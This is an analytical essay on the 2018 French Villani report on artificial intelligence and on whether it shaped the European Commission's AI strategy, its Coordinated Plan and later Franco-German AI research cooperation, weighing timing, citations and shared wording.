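# The Villani Report and the European Union's 2018 AI Strategy

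## What the Villani report proposed for Europe

The Villani report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer et al., 2018), proposed an artificial intelligence (AI) strategy for France and Europe together. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, led the study for his prime minister and made it public on 28 March 2018. On 25 April the European Commission, which drafts policy and proposes laws for the European Union (EU), published its first AI strategy, and on 7 December it issued a Coordinated Plan for joint action with the member states. In 2021 it proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, which became law in 2024.

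The EU had been working on data and digital markets for years before Villani started his report, and many governments were writing AI strategies at the time, so the ideas in the EU's 2018 strategy did not necessarily come from him. Identifying which ones did requires first knowing what he proposed.

### Origin and title

In September 2017, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave the task to Villani, a member of President Emmanuel Macron's party, La République En Marche. In the foreword to the French text (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018), Villani admits that as a young mathematician in the 1990s he badly underestimated AI. He was later surprised to find AI papers citing his research on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

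Six experts worked with Villani: a research director from Inria (the national computer science institute), four staff of the French Digital Council, and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. They interviewed 450 people in France and abroad and ran a public consultation with 1,600 participants, according to Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*. They also drew on earlier French work, including the France IA plan and a parliamentary report, both from 2017, so not everything in the Villani report was new even in France.

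The report's six parts cover data-based economic policy, research, jobs, ecology, ethics and inclusion, and extra chapters cover education, health, farming, transport and defence. The economic part is the longest and contains most of the European material. The ethics part, which includes proposals for algorithm audits and an ethics committee, is relevant mainly to the later history of the AI Act.

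Villani explained the report's title to parliament on 5 April 2018 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). He meant the French phrase "donner un sens" in three ways: giving public action a direction in a field that had grown up largely outside its reach, making sense of developments that can look obscure, and explaining them to non-experts. He also named three key words that run through every part of the report. Experimentation meant more freedom and money for trying things out, and institutions that did so routinely. Sharing covered knowledge and, above all, data. Sovereignty meant that France and Europe should keep control of a technology led by foreign powers.

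He told the members bluntly that France could not keep its rank without Europe's market, skills and political influence. With Britain leaving the EU, he said, France would have to lead the project at European level.

### The fear of becoming a digital colony

The case for sovereignty starts from how modern AI works. Machine learning systems learn from examples, so whoever holds the most data begins with an advantage, and in 2018 a handful of American and Chinese platforms held most of it. Villani and colleagues cited a study in which the big American platforms picked up almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France over one month. Russia and China, by contrast, captured most of their own users' data. China had also published a roadmap in July 2017 for an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Left alone, the team feared, France and Europe would become "digital colonies"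 of the two giants. (The metaphor had a history: the report credits the similar word "cybercolonies" to a French parliamentary report of 2013.)

The Villani report argued that Europe did not need its own Google. It considered the competition for personal data lost and expected the next one to be over data from particular sectors, such as health, transport and energy. Europe had a chance in these sectors because it already had strong companies and public services in them.

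### Data as a common good

To get that data shared, the Villani report proposed that governments treat data as a common good, meaning a resource whose use and management a community decides together. This makes reasonable economic sense, because one firm's use of a dataset doesn't use it up, and data usually gains value when someone combines it with other data. Yet in an EU-funded study from 2017, around 90% of the businesses questioned said they did not share data with other businesses.

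The Villani report argued that the state would first have to encourage companies to share data. It would open its own data, introduce companies to start-ups that could use theirs, supply standard contracts, and act as a trusted third party for pooled data. If that failed, the state could in some cases compel private firms to open data of public interest. French law already imposed such duties on certain firms, including the operators of state-owned gas and electricity networks.

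The report's most striking idea is compelling private holders to open their data, but it hedges this heavily. It rejects a general duty and favours deciding case by case and sector by sector. An earlier official review had warned that a blanket rule could infringe the freedom to do business and might mainly benefit the internet giants. The second worry is serious, because a dataset open to everyone is also open to Google. Villani answered in the April session of the Assemblée nationale that there are degrees of access. A government could let public bodies or European firms see more than others. This helps, but somebody then has to decide who gets access to each dataset.

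The Villani report proposed pursuing some of these aims through two EU reforms already under way. The Commission had announced a revision of the directive on re-using public sector information, and the report proposed using it to set terms for access to private data as well. It also called for the EU's copyright reform to let researchers use text and data mining, the automated extraction of knowledge from large collections of documents, without asking each rights holder for permission.

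Villani saw the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law due to apply from May 2018, as an advantage for European AI, though many people considered it a handicap. He argued that people share data only when they trust whoever receives it. He told parliament that protection should come first and encouragement to share second, comparing protection to a safety net that makes acrobatics possible. The GDPR also gave people a right to take their data from one service to another, and the team imagined civic uses for this right. For example, a mayor might ask residents to donate their transport app records to help improve traffic.

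The Villani report suggested that Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably have found Europe harder to enter if the GDPR had existed twenty years earlier. This guess is questionable because small European firms also have to comply with privacy law.

### An example: driving data

Driverless cars illustrate the team's idea. Each carmaker trains its system on its own recordings. It needs about a year of driving data to handle different weather, and the data applies only to the region where the cars drove, because roads and driving habits in Paris are very different from those in Mumbai. Villani and colleagues put the accepted reliability target at less than one serious malfunction per 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 test cars driving day and night would need more than eleven years to cover that many hours.

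No single manufacturer can foresee every situation that rare. If carmakers pool at least some of their recordings and test scenarios, each can train and check its cars against situations that only a competitor has met. Public bodies can add material such as footage from motorway cameras. Pooling also has a legal benefit, because after a crash a manufacturer could show that its car had passed the best tests known to the industry, not just its own.

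The weakness of pooling is that the firm with the most data has the least reason to join. La Fabrique des Mobilités, a French transport accelerator that the team admired, addressed this by letting only contributors use the pool. That works on firms that need the pool, but the state would again have to compel a firm that doesn't.

### Four sectors, sandboxes and public money

The Villani report recommended directing public money to four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Villani's team saw a strong public interest in each and a need for the state to get things started. They left out banking and insurance because private firms there were already acting on their own and preferred the state not to intervene. Each chosen sector would get a shared platform offering data, computing power and software to companies, researchers and public bodies.

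The Villani report treated only transport as ready for a directly European approach, although the strategy had Europe in its subtitle. National rules on health, defence and energy differed too much, so the report proposed that France build its own networks in those sectors first and extend them to the European level later.

Three further tools completed the plan:

- Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms can test a product under relaxed rules. A firm would file one application, and silence from the regulator for three months would count as consent. The French telecoms regulator had already started something similar.
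- Public procurement. French public bodies spent an estimated €71.5 billion a year, little of it on anything innovative. The team wanted them to act as first customers for AI firms and, where foreign competitors had a clear and unfair advantage, to be free to prefer a European supplier. EU rules mostly forbade that, so it would take European negotiations.
- A network of interdisciplinary research institutes with less paperwork, better pay and close ties to industry, to slow the loss of researchers to American companies.

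*Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, an article on the technology blog Opinions Libres, counted 135 proposals in the report and classed 113 of them as concerning the use of AI, and the market for it, in France. It considered the European passages largely for show. The count supports this view, but it understates how many of the data and procurement proposals could work only through EU law.

### The launch and the French AI strategy

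On 29 March 2018, the day after the report came out, the government held a conference at the Collège de France in Paris. The speakers included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, as well as Anja Karliczek, the German research minister, and Carlos Moedas, the EU commissioner for research. According to Cassard, Karliczek and Moedas both stressed Europe's importance and its role as a driving force. At least one commissioner therefore knew of the report four weeks before the Commission published its own strategy, though this does not show that the report influenced it.

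Macron closed the day by announcing the French AI strategy, with more than €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term. The figure came from the government, and Villani told parliament that his team had deliberately left out costings because the budget lines were too different in scale to add up sensibly. He also noted that the 2017 plan had spread the same sum over about ten years. Bertrand Pailhès, the official who coordinated the strategy, later gave the split in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2019) as about €700 million for research, €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy, with the rest going to public services.

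Of the report's proposals, those on research fared best in government policy. By November 2018 the government had shortlisted four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and ordered a supercomputer for AI, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018). It had also launched a Health Data Hub for sharing medical data. Pailhès's post came from the report, and the government kept the four sectors as examples of where it would back projects. This fit between report and policy is unsurprising, because Villani's mission ran for six months instead of the planned four, and he told parliament that the extra time had let his team work quite closely with the government before the announcement.

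Macron scaled back other proposals. The Villani report called for tripling the number of people trained in AI within three years, and Macron promised to double it. The report also called for at least doubling researchers' pay early in their careers. Opinions Libres reported that the pay proposal was already meeting resistance in government, and Macron offered individual chairs to attract leading researchers. In September 2019, Pailhès conceded that there was still no complete action plan for training.

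The French government invited companies to propose voluntary data-pooling schemes and received more than 70 replies in two months. Macron took the harder idea, compulsory data sharing, to the European level, where he hoped to start a debate on "access for general interest purposes to massive private databases" (Euractiv, 2018). A European preference in procurement was not among the four priorities of his speech, and France could not have introduced a general one alone.

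### How a French idea becomes EU policy

A report to the French prime minister has no formal standing in the EU. The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, sets the EU's political direction but passes no laws. The Commission drafts policy, manages most EU programmes and, with few exceptions, is the only body that can propose legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt it. Member states control most of their spending on research, health and defence. Villani's proposals could therefore reach the EU through Macron in the European Council, through French ministers, or through Commission officials who had read them.

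None of these routes leaves a reliable trail, and similar wording proves little. Pailhès told parliament in 2019 that the French and European strategies, which came out within weeks of each other, were strongly aligned. He may well have been right, but two governments can align because one copied the other, because they talked, or because both had read the same things. Three tests help to tell these cases apart:

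1. Acknowledgement: does the EU text cite the Villani report? A citation shows that the drafters knew of it, though it may be a courtesy. Silence is weak evidence the other way, since officials often borrow without saying so.
2. Timing: did the EU hold the idea earlier? If it did, the report cannot be the origin, although it may still have added a push.
3. Distinctiveness: is the idea specific to the report, or common to many AI strategies of the time? Nobody needed Villani to tell them that Europe should spend more on AI research.

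The Villani report could not have influenced the adoption of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, before Villani's mission existed. That doesn't settle whether the report influenced the EU with its argument that privacy law would give European AI a competitive advantage, which has to be checked against what the Commission was already saying. The proposal for compulsory access to private data seems more distinctive, but it extended a concept from existing French law, so a similar idea in an EU text could reflect French influence without being evidence of the report's influence.

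## The Commission's April 2018 strategy compared with the report

The European Commission published its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* in April 2018, four weeks after the Villani report came out. The Commission already had a draft by then, so it can't simply have read the French report and written its own version.

### The draft that came first

The EU was interested in AI before Villani started. In a May 2017 review of its digital market strategy, the Commission wrote that Europe should aim for a leading position in AI. In an annex to the Coordinated Plan, the Commission traced the Council of the EU's attention to AI to a digital summit that Estonia hosted in September 2017, the month Villani received his assignment.

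The formal request came from the European Council, which called on 19 October 2017 for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and invited the Commission to put forward a European approach, with a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. Macron was a member of the Council, so France may well have helped bring about the request. The Villani report can't have done so, because its team had been working for only six weeks.

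On 9 March 2018 the Commission called for applications to join its planned expert group, and the European Group on Ethics published its statement on AI the same day. The Agence Europe news report *Commission preparing a strategy for artificial intelligence* (2018) linked these preparations to the October summit.

Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) described a leaked draft of the strategy on 22 March, six days before the Villani report became public. The draft already had the three pillars of the final text: industrial and technological capacity, ethics and law, and jobs and skills. In it, the Commission also promised an ethics charter, money for research centres and trials of AI through local "digital innovation hubs".

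Almost any government writing about AI in 2018 would have included something on industry, ethics and jobs, so the strategy could share these themes with the report without anyone having passed the mission's ideas to Brussels early. Somebody could have done so, since Villani's mission officially ended on 8 March.

The draft and the final text differ mainly in their money and dates:

| | Draft, as reported on 22 March | Final text, 25 April |
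|---|---|---|
| EU money up to 2020 | €200 million a year through a public-private partnership; €250 million for research on societal challenges; €50 million for centres of excellence | About €1.5 billion over 2018–2020 |
| EU money after 2020 | €14 billion | No figure |
| Ethics document | Charter in early 2019 | Draft guidelines by the end of 2018 |
| Guidance on product liability | Second quarter of 2019 | Mid-2019 |

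The sums up to 2020 are hard to compare because the draft's figures cover particular items, while the €1.5 billion covers all AI spending under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. The Commission probably dropped the €14 billion because it was about to propose the EU's budget for 2021–2027. It wrote in the final text that its investment target did not pre-empt any decision on that budget.

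The Commission moved up the date for the ethics document late in the drafting. The news site EUobserver reported on two drafts of the strategy, and the more recent one still scheduled the charter for the beginning of 2019. The Commission then promised a draft by December 2018 instead of a finished charter shortly afterwards, so the change was smaller than it looks.

The Villani report could have prompted any of these changes, but so could two other events in the same few weeks. Macron announced the French AI strategy, and 24 member states and Norway signed the Declaration of cooperation. The timing of a change made after 28 March is therefore not enough to establish that the report caused it.

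### Three pillars and a €20 billion target

The April communication is a 19-page policy statement with no legal force. Its first pillar, on industrial capacity, accounts for most of the funding. The Commission was worried about private investment in AI, which in 2016 came to about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

It estimated that public and private research and development on AI in the EU totalled €4–5 billion in 2017. This was a rough number. AI made up about 13% of the Commission's own spending on digital research, and the Commission assumed a similar share for governments and companies. It wanted at least €20 billion over the three years to the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion in every year of the following decade. The first target works like this:

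1. The Commission raises its own spending by about 70%, to €1.5 billion over three years, or €500 million a year.
2. Its existing partnerships with industry, in fields such as robotics and big data, add €2.5 billion over the same period.
3. If member states and other companies make "similar investment efforts", the total reaches about €7 billion a year, or €21 billion over three years.

The Commission did not define "similar", but it probably meant a 70% rise, since that would bring €4 billion to €6.8 billion. The EU's own contribution would then be about 7% of the total, and it came out of the existing research budget. The rest would have to come from member states and private investors, which the Commission could encourage but not require to invest.

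The €20 billion target was the total for all three years, as Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, confirmed in The European Files' *AI Strategy for Europe* (2018). Gattolin, Kern and colleagues (2019), in the French Senate report *Rapport d'information sur la stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle*, misstated it at one point as €20 billion a year by 2020.

Much of the first pillar is about getting ordinary companies to use AI. The Commission planned an online platform where anyone could find data, computing power and algorithms, and it wanted its network of more than 400 digital innovation hubs to help firms use the platform. For example, a small maker of metal car parts could ask its regional hub for advice. Experts would visit the factory, propose a way to improve production with AI and put it in place, with the EU paying part of the cost.

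The second pillar concerns economic and social change. Member states run education and labour policy, so the Commission could offer little more than support. It promised retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation. It also wanted a fund for workers who lose their jobs to globalisation to cover those displaced by automation.

For the third pillar, ethics and law, the Commission promised the ethics guidelines, guidance on how the existing product liability directive applies to new technology, and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules. It announced no AI law and said only that it would review existing legislation if necessary. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted more concrete action on liability and safety, according to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*. *Policy Brief*, from the American think tank the Future of Privacy Forum,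 summed up the strategy, a little harshly but mostly fairly, as research funding, clear social goals and "more thinking about everything else".

### One mention and a footnote

The Commission mentioned the Villani report once in its April communication, in a passage on national strategies. It wrote that France had presented its strategy on 29 March, "building on the Villani report", and then discussed Germany and Finland. In a footnote on member states' investments, it cited France's €1.5 billion over five years as an example.

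In its April 2018 communication, the Commission credited the Villani Report with shaping French policy, but did not credit it with anything in the Commission's own policy.

The passage on ethics guidelines makes a useful comparison, because there the Commission did name its models. It would build on the work of the European Group on Ethics and take inspiration from other efforts, such as the Asilomar principles, the draft Montréal Declaration and a list of ten principles from the trade union federation UNI Global Union. The Villani report has a whole part on ethics, and the Commission left it off this list. (The list may simply be older than the report.)

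France and the Commission both announced €1.5 billion, France over five years and the Commission over three. Nothing in the documents supports the idea that the Commission chose its total so that a single member state wouldn't outbid it, though the lack of such a total in the press account of the March draft would be consistent with that.

### Where the two texts agree

Data seems to be the largest area of agreement. On public data, though, any influence went from the Commission to the Villani report. The Commission had announced its revision of the rules on public sector information before the report came out, and it published the revision alongside the April communication. It had also already proposed the copyright exception for text and data mining that Villani's team wanted.

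The match is closer on private data. The Commission issued guidance on sharing private data and planned a support centre offering legal and technical help, much like the advice and standard contracts that Villani's team wanted from the state. Still, Villani's team had foreign models for this approach, which the Commission could have found on its own. Britain's Open Data Institute had been encouraging companies to open their data for several years, and an American transport agency pooled data from competing airlines and gave them the resulting statistics.

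Other overlaps are weaker still. The March draft already included money for centres of excellence, so the Commission didn't need the report to suggest research centres. Regulatory sandboxes appear only in one line about testing facilities after 2020, and the Commission defined them as testing grounds for business models that are "not (yet) regulated". Villani's sandboxes went further, because they would relax existing rules.

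Both texts call for research into explainable AI, systems whose decisions people can understand. But the GDPR already gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. The European Parliament had also proposed the pilot project on algorithms that the Commission adopted under this heading.

The timing test doesn't settle where the Commission got its argument that privacy law would help European AI. The Commission described the GDPR as a major step towards trust and wrote that Europe's approach creates "a competitive edge", which is very close to Villani's view. The European Council's request of October 2017 had treated data protection as a condition for AI policy, without calling it an advantage. In one of the drafts that EUobserver described, the EU would use its credibility on rights to lead the international debate, but the date of that draft is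 unclear. Macron also made a related case to the magazine *Wired*, saying that Europe had to take part in the AI revolution if it wanted to defend its own way of dealing with privacy.

The best evidence of borrowing is the specific details the two texts share. Both contain the phrase "making the AI value chain greener". Villani's team suggested joint degrees in law and AI, and the Commission suggested them "in law or psychology and AI". Villani's team also wanted users of automated public services to have the right to know whether they are dealing with a civil servant or a virtual assistant, and the right to ask for human help. The Commission wrote that people should know whether they are communicating with a machine, and that policymakers should consider when to tell them how to reach a human. The last similarity is the most striking because the same two ideas appear together and in the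 same order.

These similarities don't prove that the Commission drew on the Villani report. "Value chain" is ordinary Commission vocabulary, and the Villani report links a greener value chain to open hardware and software, while the April communication links it to energy-efficient technology. Agence Europe's account of the March draft mentioned none of these details, but a short news story would have left them out anyway. Still, a few useful details in an existing structure are roughly what one would expect to find if a Commission official had consulted the French report while finishing the text.

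### What the Commission left out

The ideas that best distinguish the Villani report from other AI strategies are mostly missing from the April communication.

The two documents differ most clearly on sovereignty. The April communication doesn't contain the word, and comes closest to the idea when it warns that the EU could become "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". This is a concern about markets, and much milder than the Villani report's warning about becoming a digital colony.

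Villani's team wanted Europe to resist trade agreements that would let data flow freely out of the EU. They considered the Privacy Shield, which then covered many transfers of personal data to the United States, acceptable only as a stopgap. The Commission wrote about the free flow of data inside the EU but didn't discuss transfers abroad. Gattolin and colleagues noticed this gap. They credited Villani with raising the question of keeping European data in Europe and added that the EU might have to be firmer about it in future.

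The Commission also listed eight application areas for research, including farming, manufacturing, energy and public administration, instead of concentrating on four sectors as Villani had proposed. Defence, one of Villani's four, isn't on the list. The Commission had to satisfy 28 member states, and would have found it difficult to tell some of them that their strongest industry wasn't a priority. But the result is that the effort is spread too thinly, as Villani's team had warned. Several people who spoke to the French senators had the same worry about the EU's plans.

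The Commission's strategy also leaves out the compulsory opening of private data. The Commission called on companies "to recognise the importance" of re-using non-personal data, and said it would keep studying how to make more data available. Villani also encouraged companies, but backed this with the threat of compulsion. That threat was the distinctive part of his proposal, so its absence matters more than the overlap on guidance and contracts.

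The Commission wanted to explore joint procurement of innovative AI after 2020, but it didn't suggest that public buyers should prefer European suppliers. This is unsurprising, since the Commission polices the single market and a European preference would have meant changing rules it normally defends.

These omissions show that the strategy was not simply the French report adapted for Europe. They don't show that anyone in Brussels considered Villani's ideas and rejected them, because four weeks is very little time to add a controversial policy to a nearly finished text, even for officials who like it.

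### Signs of direct contact

There is little evidence of contact between the people behind the two texts, which makes the similarities less significant. Villani's foreword lists the places his team visited abroad, including Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin and Tel Aviv, but not Brussels. His team could still have spoken to Commission officials in Paris or by telephone. Moedas attended the launch in Paris, but the Commission's draft had already leaked by then.

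The Commission said it was responding to the European Council. IP-Watch (2018) quoted its announcement that the strategy "follows European leaders' call for a European approach on AI". Gabriel's article in The European Files, five months later, mentions neither France nor Villani. Her silence is weak evidence, because a commissioner who speaks for the whole EU has good reason not to single out one country's report.

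Stix (2019), a Cambridge researcher outside the EU institutions, gave the same account in *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*. The survey described the April communication as a response to the European Council and mentioned the Villani report only among national strategies, as one that proposed direct steps to counter the loss of researchers.

The French senators made the strongest claim for their own country, writing that the Villani report and the government plan that followed had put France "en pointe", at the forefront, of action on AI in Europe. They were well placed to know, because their committee had set up its working group on AI on 19 October 2017, the day the European Council made its request, and they had interviewed both Villani and Khalil Rouhana, a deputy director-general in the Commission's digital department.

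Yet when the senators explained where the April communication came from, they named the European Council's request and the Declaration of cooperation, but not Villani. Their claim is reasonable if it means that France moved early, since it had a funded strategy almost eight months before Germany adopted one. But the senators' resolution suggests that other countries hadn't followed it on industrial policy. In it they regretted, "once again", that Europe had no real industrial policy, and they asked the EU to let member states subsidise AI jointly under an exception to its state aid rules that the Commission had mentioned in a footnote in April 2018.

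## Franco-German cooperation and the Coordinated Plan

The Villani Report recommended that France and Germany start the European industrial policy that the French senators later found missing. It saw Italy as a likely third partner because the north of the country was strong in robotics. It also suggested that Swiss companies and universities could help, even though Switzerland is not in the EU.

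### An axis that Berlin was already planning

Villani's team wanted the partners to develop robotics, among other fields. Many robots used no AI in 2018, and the team thought Europe could lead in combining the two because American companies didn't yet dominate, despite the publicity around Boston Dynamics. French, German and Italian groups were already prominent in a proposal for a large European robotics project.

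The other field was transport, where French and German carmakers and their suppliers gave Europe a big market. Macron had announced plans for an agency for disruptive innovation, modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that funds risky research. The Villani Report proposed making AI for transport one of the new agency's priorities.

European firms had stopped making the most advanced processors, and the Villani Report expressed doubt that they could catch up by copying Asian factories. It suggested focusing on new energy-saving designs, such as neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by keeping memory and computation close together. Experts consulted for the report said that OVH was the only European cloud company that could compete internationally.

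The Franco-German part of the Villani report's proposal wasn't original. Germany's governing parties had already promised a publicly run AI centre with France in their coalition agreement, *Koalitionsvertrag zwischen CDU, CSU und SPD* (2018), dated 7 February, seven weeks before the report came out. Villani's team had visited Berlin and may have picked up the idea there. The German parties also promised a digital research centre with Poland, according to a Bundestag paper. The Villani report's choice of robotics and transport, and of Italy as a partner, was more distinctive.

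### How a centre became a "virtual centre"

In June 2018 the French and German governments met at Meseberg, near Berlin, and promised "to set up a joint French-German centre for research on artificial intelligence". The promise takes up one line of their *Meseberg Declaration* (2018), which is mostly about migration, defence and the euro. Shortly before the meeting, the two countries' research ministers had called for European "technological sovereignty", according to Internationales Büro's *France and Germany driving innovation in Europe*. The ministers were therefore using Villani's key word, although their examples were microelectronics and breakthrough innovation.

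The plan for a centre soon weakened. In a July outline of its AI strategy, the German government wrote only of linking and expanding centres of expertise with France. That same month, the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, was in Paris supporting an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, Chrétien (2018) argued that Europe needed better links between research, infrastructure and companies more than it needed an AI giant, a view close to Villani's.

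On 1 October the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that there would be no physical centre. According to the newspaper, the German federal states had their own interests in the location, while researchers wanted somewhere that would attract experts from abroad. Finding a site was so difficult in Germany alone that the government preferred to connect existing institutes.

When opposition members of parliament asked about this, the German government replied in the Bundestag's *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) that it had never looked for a site, so no search could have failed, and had never intended to create a central institute. It said it had agreed with France on a network, or "virtual centre", based on what both countries already had. This is hard to reconcile with a coalition agreement that promised to build a centre, although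 neither that agreement nor the Meseberg declaration said that everything had to be in one place.

The government had decent arguments for a network. It could start quickly, existing institutes wouldn't have to hand work over to a new one, and students in many places would benefit. But someone would have to provide the network's staff and budget, and the government couldn't say what it would cost.

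On 18 December, eleven days after the Commission issued the Coordinated Plan, Altmaier and his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, set up a working group on AI. They asked it to look at cross-border experimental zones, access to data, common standards and help for smaller firms. The two economy ministries' *Franco-German press release* (2018) says the initiative "shall pioneer the European efforts" based on the plan.

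This was very close to Villani's proposal, with two countries going first and the others following, but the ministers announced no money for it. On the same day, they signed a declaration on battery factories, for which Germany alone had reserved €1 billion up to 2022. They hoped to fund those factories under the exception to state aid rules that the French senators wanted to use for AI.

The two countries then included AI in the Aachen Treaty of 22 January 2019. They agreed in Article 21 to cooperate more closely within their national AI strategies, and they made the network one of the treaty's priority projects. The treaty did not commit them to any particular sum or institution. Dittrich found in *Franco-german cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* that concrete proposals for cooperation were "largely missing" from both national strategies.

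Four ministries signed a roadmap for the network in Toulouse on 16 October 2019. According to the Conseil des ministres franco-allemand's *Propositions conjointes sur l'Enseignement supérieur, la Recherche et l'Innovation* (2019), the network would be based on six German centres and four French institutes, with Inria coordinating the French side. France had created those institutes after the Villani report called for them, so the report helped supply the French half of the network, although the idea of a joint centre was older.

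According to Dittrich's *In 2020, France and Germany must take AI cooperation to the next level* (2019), the roadmap also provided for working groups on mobility, health, the environment and digital manufacturing. The first three match Villani's priority sectors, and digital manufacturing replaced defence. Italy was not part of the network, but the Italian, French and German economy ministers met in Rome in October 2023 and called for AI to be at the heart of EU industrial policy, according to Agence Europe (*Italy, Germany and France want to put artificial intelligence at heart of ...*).

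### What the two governments paid for

The research ministers signed a declaration of intent for the network in April 2020, according to ML2R's *Germany and France sign Joint Declaration of Intent* (2020). They opened their first joint call for projects that October. Each side put up €5 million, according to ANR's *MESRI-BMBF German-French Joint Call For Proposals on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). Universities and research institutes could apply for four-year projects of their own or for three-year projects with companies. The trade publication ActuIA reported that 21 projects shared €12 million.

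In 2022 the ministries offered up to €7 million each in a second call (ANR, *German-French joint call for proposals on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The two calls together funded 29 projects with about €25 million, according to *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* by the German and French research ministries (BMFTR and MESR). If both counts are right, the second call funded only eight projects, but much larger ones.

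The economy ministries ran a separate call for industry. Agence Europe's *Franco-German call for projects on artificial intelligence* (2021) put the offer at €10 million from each country over three years. The German economy ministry, BMWK (2022), announced five winners with €17.9 million between them:

- AIOLOS, to detect epidemics early and predict how they spread
- CONTRAILS, to measure how aircraft vapour trails affect the climate
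- RenovAIte, to plan large renovations of homes and streets
- GreenBotAI, to make factory robots more flexible and halve the energy their applications use
- GANResilRob, to teach robots tasks remotely and adjust production when supplies fail

Two of the five are in robotics, as Villani's team would have wanted. None concerns cars, a field in which the team thought France and Germany were especially strong, although the research calls were open to transport projects.

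The three calls add up to about €43 million for 34 projects. France had promised €1.5 billion for AI over five years and Germany €3 billion over seven, so the joint calls were worth about 1% of their combined plans. There were also smaller schemes. *Cooperation with Partners in France and Japan*, from the German research foundation (DFG), describes nine projects with Japan worth about €7 million. Villani's team never costed its Franco-German proposals, but the industrial policy it had in mind was surely bigger than this.

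In 2025, when the network was six years old, the research ministries agreed to renew the partnership. They promised regular meetings, support for exchanges of researchers and a process for choosing joint strategic projects. They also promised to present their cooperation better, for example with a joint website.

A permanent centre came only in 2026, when Inria and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) signed an agreement on 18 June to create a French-German Center on AI, according to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The institutes planned to open offices at their existing sites from July and start the first programmes late in the year. Joint teams would work with companies in manufacturing, health and mobility to turn research into prototypes. Other universities and institutes could join the centre.

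DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, said the partners were "moving beyond mere declarations of intent". This is fair, since the new centre has a permanent structure that the network lacked. But the centre comes eight years after Meseberg and still has no single site, and DFKI announced no budget for it. Its first programmes are due to start in late 2026, so it can't yet count as a result.

### A plan without obligations

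The Coordinated Plan developed separately through the EU institutions. It began with the Declaration of cooperation, which 24 member states and Norway signed on 10 April 2018, twelve days after Macron announced the French AI strategy. The declaration opened with the European Council's request of October 2017. Access to data was central to it, according to Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence*. Gabriel, the digital commissioner, told the press that the declaration confirmed the three areas the Commission was already working on.

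The remaining four member states signed later. The Commission proposed a joint plan in its April communication, and the European Council endorsed the proposal in June. Officials from the member states, Norway, and Switzerland met with the Commission several times between June and November to write the plan.

The result was the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a short policy statement with a much longer annex of actions. It covers four main areas:

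| Area | Plans up to 2020 | Proposals after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | €50 million for networks of research centres; €100 million for start-ups in AI and blockchain | At least €1 billion a year for AI from two EU programmes; up to €1.5 billion for test sites |
| Data | About €35 million for health data projects; a support centre for data sharing | Up to €1 billion for a common European data space |
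| Talent | Joint PhD programmes linked to research centres | €700 million for advanced digital skills |
| Trust | Ethics guidelines; a report on gaps in safety and liability rules | No sum |

The health projects show how the Commission wanted to pool data. Patients would donate anonymised medical images, starting with the most common cancers, to a shared database used to train AI to improve diagnosis, so no hospital would have to build such a collection alone. This resembles the voluntary data donation that Villani's team had imagined for transport apps, though the Commission could have arrived at the idea independently.

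The Commission asked every member state to produce a national AI strategy, including investment levels and measures, by mid-2019, but could not require it. In the annex, it wrote that all member states "need to" have a strategy, but it only "encouraged" them to adopt one and left the form and contents to each country. Funding after 2020 depended on budgets that the EU hadn't yet adopted, and the €20 billion investment target was no more binding than it had been in April.

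### Traces of the Villani report in the plan

The Commission mentioned the Villani report once in April 2018 and not at all in December's Coordinated Plan. The plan named France and Germany among five countries with AI strategies, alongside Finland, Sweden and the UK. Its annex also listed Germany among the countries still writing one, probably because Berlin had adopted its strategy only three weeks earlier. The Commission gave France and Germany no special role as a pair, though Altmaier and Le Maire later claimed one for their countries.

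Much of the plan predated the report or came from the April package. The Commission had been supporting digital innovation hubs and large-scale trials under a 2016 strategy, and its partnerships with the robotics and big data industries dated from 2014.

The Commission's plans matched only some of the Villani Report's more distinctive ideas. In April, the Commission intended regulatory sandboxes only for unregulated business models, but by December it wrote of "relaxing specific legal and regulatory requirements for the duration of the sandbox", almost exactly as Villani's team had proposed. It also suggested a single contact point for companies, much like the team's single application file. However, it limited sandboxes to areas where the law already gave regulators some leeway, and it left out the team's rule that silence means consent.

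The Commission had avoided the word "sovereignty" in April, but now it wanted Europe to establish its "strategic autonomy in AI". It supported European processors, mentioned neuromorphic designs, and suggested that governments could use their combined buying power in cybersecurity to help "EU-developed solutions" grow. This was closer to Villani's ideas on procurement, although the Commission still proposed no legal preference for European suppliers.

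The Commission took the opposite position from Villani on data leaving Europe, promising continued "openness to international data flows", including through free trade agreements, provided that EU privacy rules applied. It also named financial services, which Villani had deliberately left out, as an important sector, and it kept data sharing between companies voluntary.

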